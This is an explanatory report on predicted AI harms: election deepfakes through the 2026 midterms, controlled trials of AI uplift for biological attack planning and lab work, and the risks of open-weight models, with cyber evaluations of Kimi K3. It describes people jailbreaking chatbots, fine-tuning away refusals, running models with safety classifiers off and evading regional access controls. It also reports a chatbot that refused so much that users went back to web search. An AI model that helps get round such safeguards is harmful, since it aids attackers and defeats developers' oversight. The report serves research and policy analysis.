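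It is unclear whether the clip affected the result. SMER beat Progressive Slovakia by five points, but most polls had already put it ahead. Łabuz and Nehring found a slight movement towards SMER in the last days and no significant fall for Progressive Slovakia. They put the deviation at about one percentage point, which could be noise but could also matter a great deal when parties are trying to form a coalition. Ordinary polls cannot reliably detect a shift that small, since a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. The clip probably did not decide which party came first, but it may have changed a few seats.

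Muharrem İnce withdrew from Turkey's 2023 presidential race near the end of the campaign, after fake pornographic material of him spread on social media. He had about 5% support, and Łabuz and Nehring think his exit may have redistributed some votes, though they do not consider it decisive. The attack worked by humiliating him and did not need to persuade the public about his politics. Stockwell reports that people also made sexual deepfakes of women in British politics during the 2024 campaign. He warns that such attacks may discourage women from standing for office, a harm that lawmakers have since treated as a separate problem.

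The Turkish campaign also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a deepfake. President Erdoğan's team used a clip that seemed to show his main opponent with a leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group that Turkey treats as terrorist. The media called it a deepfake, but someone had probably just spliced two real videos together.

### Real recordings dismissed as fakes

Once people know that deepfakes exist, a politician can call a genuine recording fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend", and politicians can exploit it without using AI.

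During the 2024 US campaign, Donald Trump falsely said that AI had generated a crowd of Harris supporters and a montage of his own gaffes. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible".

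Sometimes nobody can tell whether a recording is a deepfake. In April 2023 a member of India's ruling party released audio in which an opposition politician, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse his own party of illegal financial dealings. Thiagarajan suggested that the audio might be a deepfake, and later analysis was inconclusive.

False suspicions of AI use can also harm ordinary people. During the British election, social media users decided that one candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, and he received online abuse. Stockwell partly blames exaggerated talk about AI threats for creating the conditions for such rumours. Łabuz and Nehring make a similar point, citing research in which repeated warnings about deepfakes made people less trusting and more likely to label real material as fake. If they are right, some of the people who warned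 about deepfakes helped to cause a harm that counts of viral deepfakes do not include.

### What the counts cannot show

Counting viral deepfakes does not show whether they changed votes. To estimate a deepfake's effect, researchers would have to compare the votes of people who saw it with those of similar people who did not. Łabuz and Nehring say there is no adequate method for doing this, and they doubt that anyone can determine exactly how far a deepfake's influence extends. Zeve Sanderson of New York University told NPR that nobody yet had a rigorous sense of how people had used generative AI at scale, or for what.

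Researchers cannot see most private messages. In India, friends of a trader in Jaipur sent him AI memes on WhatsApp that mocked the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. He enjoyed them but said he had already made up his mind. His case is known because a reporter asked him, but no database will contain the forwards that reached other people. Postiglione and colleagues list private networks among the gaps in their data.

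Coverage is also thinner in some countries than others. Łabuz and Nehring first searched for reports in English and added local media where they could, so they may have missed cases that only the local press covered. Stockwell expects more trouble in local and regional contests, where voters are more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

Deepfakes can also have an effect without fooling anyone. The Indonesian party Golkar published a video in which an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom many people accuse of past human rights abuses, used cartoon avatars to look likeable, and he won the presidency. Farid said that fakes like these polluted public information until "people just started to give up". He did not think deepfakes had changed the outcome of the US election, but he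 believed they had influenced people's thinking.

These gaps matter less for judging whether a last-minute fake swung an election than for judging slower effects. Such a fake can only swing a national election if a great many people see it, and fact-checkers and journalists tend to notice anything seen that widely. The counts are therefore good evidence that no last-minute fake decided the 2024 elections in the United States, Britain or France, but weak evidence about trust, small contests and countries where few people were looking for fakes. Some experts also credit new laws and company safeguards for the lack of disruption, but the counts can't show whether they are right.

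### From 2025 to the US midterms

Ireland came close to the feared scenario in October 2025. Days before its presidential election, a fake news bulletin on social media seemed to show the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. She denounced it, Meta took it down, and she won easily.

American campaigns were still cautious that year. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns and other political actors were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the media and the public. Much of that caution had gone by the following spring. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a deepfake video of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, the video was labeled "AI-generated" and its words came from social media posts Talarico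 had written years earlier. Republicans were also making AI ads about one another. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes a deepfake from a congressional primary in Kentucky that showed Representative Thomas Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen.

In May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, began reporting on ads that use AI. Its researchers look for news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and they say they are certainly missing some ads. The first two totals below come from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the third from Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026), and the last from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026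 midterms* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified | Spending on them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | Solender |
| 12 November | Not given | $187 million | Deck |

Spending for the whole 2024 cycle was about $50,000, according to *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026). That number may be too low, because the project's regular tracking started later. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, spending would still have risen more than 300-fold. Deck reports that Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads.

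The total covers any ad that campaigns made or enhanced with AI, including harmless fantasy. The Republican candidate for governor of New York ran one in which the Tooth Fairy struggled to find cash for children. Others were much closer to what people had feared. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign showed his opponent, Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon. In Michigan, a political action committee placed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated family photo and at a board game with a "Death to America" card. The committee disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud. In Georgia, an ad that showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments had no such disclosure, and state law did not require it. Solender counted four states that prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more that require some disclosure. No federal law deals with them specifically.

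Solender wrote that the warnings about deepfakes "are coming true". That is fair for the first step, cheap fabrication. The later steps look different, because these ads came mostly from known parties and committees that paid to run them for weeks or months, and their targets had time to answer. Talarico filmed himself walking past television sets playing the attacks, and another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI."

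Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, called him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, but he won. The result shows that a candidate can win despite a large number of these ads, but not that they had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. Republicans lost heavily at every level that year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the ads from everything else. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

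Covert operations also continued. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some outlets published them. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, also tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced it themselves. A voter who asked one about a suspicious clip could easily get the wrong answer.

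## What trials of AI help with biology measured

People could check warnings about election deepfakes once the elections were held, but a few years without a serious biological attack would be normal with or without chatbots. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, with a median death toll of zero. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much a model helps people with the kind of work an attacker would have to do.

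The trials measured uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than similar people do without it. Measuring this requires a control group, so researchers usually give everyone internet access, give AI to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two halves.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the help novices got from the AI company's new model, Beam, with the help a control group got from Kimi K3, a rival model. Reflection chose this comparison to estimate marginal risk, meaning how much releasing Beam would add to the risk. The trial was small, the novices only wrote plans, and the result was not statistically significant.

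### The two studies of January 2024

Mouton and colleagues tested whether the models of summer 2023 made it easier for a small group to plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three, ideally including a strategist, a biologist and someone who knew language models, played the attackers. Each team got one of four fictional scenarios, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks to write a plan, working up to 80 hours per person. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had a chatbot too. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

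Plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans reached the range that the experts considered satisfactory. One of the two chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the internet, so the result partly reflects how well its safeguards worked.

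RAND also tried three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two had little knowledge of biology or language models, and they came last and third from last of the fifteen teams despite having a chatbot. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, came first, but mainly by reading scientific papers carefully. Its plan also did not go through the group review that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

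OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was larger and shorter than the first study. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. Graders marked the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing which involved AI. On average, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

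### How "not significant" came to mean "no risk"

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Both studies had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Based on RAND's published figures, a chatbot's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have improved the typical internet-only plan by almost a quarter. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects.

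OpenAI's result also depended on a statistical choice. Because it compared the groups on many measures, which made chance findings more likely, it applied a standard correction that set a higher bar for each one. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had looked only at that measure, since it would not have needed the correction. Critics reasonably objected to the correction. It protects against false alarms, but OpenAI had designed the study as a "tripwire" and had written that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

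Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that RAND had claimed more than its evidence supported. He quoted RAND as concluding that "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". The study's much narrower result was that it found no detectable difference between the plans its teams wrote, and the teams did nothing beyond writing plans. Walsh made a similar complaint about OpenAI, whose participants had looked up information and not made anything.

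The full RAND report was more careful than the short version. In it, Mouton and colleagues said that they had not measured how far the models fell short of being useful to an attacker, and they advised monitoring later models. But a reader with only ten minutes would have come away with the short version, which was about risk in general.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Neither study tested people in a laboratory, but a 2025 pilot by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory did. Ten novices tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Those with AI tended to do better, but ten participants are too few to show much.

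*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between late June and late August 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 people, chosen at random, had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with training in safety and in using language models but none in biology.

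Participants had to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself. These three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up task in handling small volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

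Four people with AI finished all three core tasks, against five without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
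| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is the main outcome the researchers registered in advance, and it shows no benefit from AI. Most of the other rows lean toward a benefit. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

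The two patterns are compatible because so few people finished everything. As Active Site pointed out, one or two lucky participants could swing the overall result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times (a lower chance of success with AI) to 2.62 times. They built this model after seeing the low completion rates, so its estimate deserves less weight than the main result.

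The trial was much less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues chose its size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the completion rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what a novice could do in eight weeks, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

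The trial began just before the period for which Amodei had warned, in 2023, of a substantial risk that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces". It used models with their safety classifiers off, yet novices, at least, still lacked some of those pieces. The trial also did not cover everything an attacker would need, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

The result also became outdated quickly. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, wrote for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He proposed repeating such trials about every six months. He thought finding people who could run one was a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million cost. By November 2026 Reflection had started laboratory trials for its more capable models.

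### Much larger gains on a screen

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published their results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI helped novices greatly. They gave 57 people without serious biology experience difficult questions and computer-based problems from eight test sets. Some of the problems took up to 13 hours. The models were from the same generation as those in Active Site's trial.

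Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87, and even the low end of that range is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues also had scores on four test sets from experts who had worked without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. That comparison probably favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The written test results also come from only ten people, who took turns working with and without AI.

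The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Participants apparently failed to get good answers from the models, or got them and made them worse. About 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

AI made a large difference on written tests and little difference in the laboratory, partly because the two teams measured different things. A written test requires only a correct answer, but someone in a laboratory must also carry it out with steady hands, keep samples free of contamination and notice when cells look unhealthy. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

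Novices also have trouble noticing when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert would have caught some of these mistakes or asked a better follow-up question.

Some participants may not have used the models well. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. However, Hong and colleagues did not find that heavier users did better. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

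Participants had to succeed at three tasks in a row to finish the core sequence, so a chatbot's help with two of them was not enough if they failed the third. That is closer to a real attacker's situation than a test that scores each question separately. But a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks or avoid asking strangers for advice, as the participants did. For reasons like these, Righetti warned that laboratory trials may understate what AI can do in the world.

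### Trained people

Many biosecurity researchers think the people to watch are trained biologists, not novices. A biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge can judge a model's answers and act on them, so a useful model should help trained people well before it helps beginners. Past attackers also tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, though its attempt to use botulinum toxin failed because, according to Mouton and colleagues, the group did not understand the bacterium. American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence scientist.

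The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, while people already expert in the subject are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than new abilities.

The written trials give this view some support. The biologists in OpenAI's trial gained over three times as much from GPT-4 as the students did, though the biologists also had a version that did not refuse requests. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well on a virus-related planning task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 participants, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise, and those without it scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

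By the middle of 2026 researchers had published about eleven trials comparing people with and without AI on biological tasks, but none had tested trained biologists in the lab. Experts are scarce and differ a lot from one another, which makes it hard to form two comparable groups. Researchers could get around this by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. Righetti called for pilots of expert trials to begin immediately.

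The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a large scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. Small gains for novices could therefore matter more than large gains for experts. But this assumes that a novice who gets some help is a serious threat, and the Active Site trial suggests that very few were in 2025.

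Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion from the 2024 study, which RAND also published. They used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users towards making biological weapons. The examples show what guidance a model can give, but without a control group they don't show how much further someone would get with a model than without one.

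### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the outcome of the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. Their median answers for the share of novices finishing the core tasks appear in Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*:

| | Internet only | With AI |
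|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions came closest, and those of the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. The virologists' main error was overrating beginners in general. By the medians, they expected AI to raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The groups were small, so these differences are rough.

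The institute also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents such as laboratory leaks, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group finished the core tasks. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was one obstacle among several, since a large increase in skill only roughly doubled their estimate.

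They did not expect such an increase soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because people who have just overestimated a technology may overcorrect, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests.

### Known attempts up to late 2026

In March 2024 Walsh knew of no reported case of someone misusing biology with AI's help. By late 2026 people had asked AI for such help, and some of these cases looked serious, but there was no publicly known biological attack involving AI.

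*ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать биологическое оружие, пишет WSJ* (Zakharova, 2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Vesti of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes cases that came to light in July 2026. Users had asked ChatGPT that February how to make a biological weapon and the poison ricin. Biologists who later examined the answers judged them dangerously accurate, and OpenAI blocked the accounts. The summary does not mention anyone having acted on the answers, or how much they added to what the users could have found online, which is what a control group is used to measure.

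Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave a stronger case for concern. It covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that this included five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. The people involved were scientists, which fits the argument about trained users. They had evaded the controls that keep people in certain regions from using Claude and hidden the purpose of their work.

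In one case in May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company was worried partly because the work would take place at a military research institute. But such research can also lead to vaccines, and Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the results into a weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts because it thought the consequences of missing a real weapons programme would be too serious.

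Others were less cautious. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described the scientists as using the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic had not established. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions, their countries and most of the pathogens, so outsiders have little evidence for judging who is right.

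## Open-weight models after their release

Anthropic could ban the scientists it suspected in 2026 because their requests passed through its own service. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no accounts to ban. Three features of open release worried people in particular:

- Nobody can undo it. The developer can delete the file from a website, but copies on other people's computers go on working, and their owners can share them.
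- Users can remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the model a little further, on examples of it complying, until it stops refusing. This extra training, called fine-tuning, costs far less than building a model.
- The developer cannot see how people use it, since a model on somebody's own machine sends nothing back.

Closed models have a weaker form of the second problem, because people bypass their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. But the developer of a closed model can spot a jailbreak and fix the weakness for all users at once.

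### The leak of LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within days the whole model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single company controls. On 6 June, a week after the extinction statement, Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk before releasing the model. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that heard from Amodei and Bengio seven weeks later.

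They listed everyday dangers such as spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and did not mention biological weapons. As evidence, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money, but LLaMA wrote it. They also pointed to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people had already used to make pornographic deepfakes of real women. They reported less about LLaMA itself, mainly that people used it to write Tinder profiles and automate the conversations.

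The senators conceded that people had misused ChatGPT too, and that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. They mainly argued that a company can correct a closed model after something goes wrong, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". Zuckerberg declined to comment, according to VentureBeat, but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science.

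In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues considered the larger dangers of disinformation, targeted scam emails and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Gopal and colleagues reported the same year that open language models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic.

### What an open model adds

The main reply to these warnings was that they lacked a comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agreed that nobody can recall or monitor open weights. But Gopal's information about pandemic viruses was also on the internet, so an open model that repeated it might add no danger. They proposed six steps for working out the marginal risk of open models:

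1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse than closed models or older tools do.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that the six were not necessarily wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had raised the risk.

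The researchers then assessed two cases. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models to repair their software first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with an open model. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, some of these models ran on an iPhone, and there were already victims.

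The paper's conclusion on hacking depended on the stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Its conclusion on biology relied on the two small trials of January 2024. Some of the 25 co-authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

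The US commerce department took up the same approach. Biden's 2023 order had told it to report on open weights, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gathered 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater for future open models than for those already public.

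NTIA wrote that no current model gave more help with biological and similar weapons than the internet did, a stronger claim than those trials could support. It found the added risk of hacking unclear. It noted that Llama 2, Meta's next open model, may have helped attackers steal employees' login details, and thought phishing was probably the largest near-term concern.

NTIA considered restricting open weights or actively promoting them, but chose to watch the field and prepare to act. It said there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were justified or ever would be. It advised the government to collect evidence on risks, measure how far open models trailed closed ones, and set thresholds for when it might restrict access.

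NTIA acknowledged that this plan had a serious weakness, because proof of danger might appear only after a dangerous model was already public. Its third test has a related problem. If each developer compares its model only with the last one released, ten small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. The baseline can move quickly, as when Reflection's trial of its Beam model used Kimi K3, then only months old, as the comparison. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model does not justify publishing another.

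Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object more generally to waiting for proof. They argue that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions led engineers to neglect warnings before it exploded in 1986. They also argue that governments make evidence harder to get when they delay disclosure rules for lack of it. This criticism applies only partly to NTIA, which had proposed gathering evidence and requiring audits if necessary. But Trump revoked the order behind NTIA's work less than six months later.

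### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

Open models improved quickly after that. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to the best American models at step-by-step reasoning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses R1 to show that a comparison on release day is not enough, because better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still jailbreak the model, and later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

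In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell short of the "High" capability level in its safety policy.

By mid-2026, Chinese developers were making the most capable open models for hacking. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu, led in June, and Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K3 overtook it in July.

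American businesses adopted these models widely. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation under the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told the investigators that Chinese models helped it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one could take six months.

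The chairmen compared this with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, but they also called for a national effort to build American open-weight models. Much of the chairmen's alarm was therefore about the models' Chinese origin rather than their openness.

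### Safe, or merely behind?

One explanation for the lack of disaster is that open release turned out to be safe. LLaMA's weights have circulated for nearly four years and R1's for nearly two, with no publicly known mass-casualty attack involving either. Active Site's laboratory trial gives this explanation some support. It tested closed models with their safety classifiers off, which are roughly equivalent to equally capable open models, and they did not greatly change what novices could do.

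That explanation already fails for sexual imagery. It is also weaker than it seems for other misuse, because people learn about the abuse of closed models largely from companies that search their own records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the biology cases. Nobody does this for models on private computers, so even if criminals used open and closed models equally often, far fewer cases involving open models would come to light.

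The other explanation is that open models trailed the frontier, so the quiet period is weak evidence of what a highly capable one would do. This is easier to test, and the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models, UK AISI and CAISI, did so in July 2026. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) just before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights.

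In one exercise, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Another exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5.

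The lag was real but shrinking. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so this success does not mean Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, scored zero on one of the firm's hacking tests. So in the years to 2025, when the predicted harms from autonomous hacking did not arrive, models mostly could not do the hacking people feared.

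By September 2026 the gap between open models and the frontier had barely shrunk, but a five-month-old frontier model could do more damage. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee's chairmen concluded that people could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind". The American developer had a commercial reason to stress the threat from a free competitor, but a US government agency separately rated Zhipu's model the most capable open one yet for hacking.

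Reports of attacks came soon afterwards. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It was one of many AI-assisted attacks that autumn, when such attacks were rising. These cases fit the view that, at least in hacking, little harm had occurred earlier because the models were weak. They do not show that open weights were essential, since the attackers might have succeeded with stolen access to a closed model.

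### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot acted as though the lag had been providing the protection. In October 2026 it announced a successor to Kimi K3 and published an unusually frank account of the new model's hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

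To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained on everything. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections on. The models received the source code and a short hint, and had to gain full control. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, which include Moonshot's own test of a rival's model:

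| Model | Weights published | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | No | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Yes | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Yes | 81.0% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3. This mattered for marginal risk because the full version would have done better on this test than DeepSeek's open model, while the released version did slightly worse. On these figures, an attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model gained nothing from Moonshot's.

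Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that defenders needed open models too, for example to check old code that nobody reviews. Moonshot may have had other motives. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), summarising a Reuters story, reports that China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before, and that the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips.

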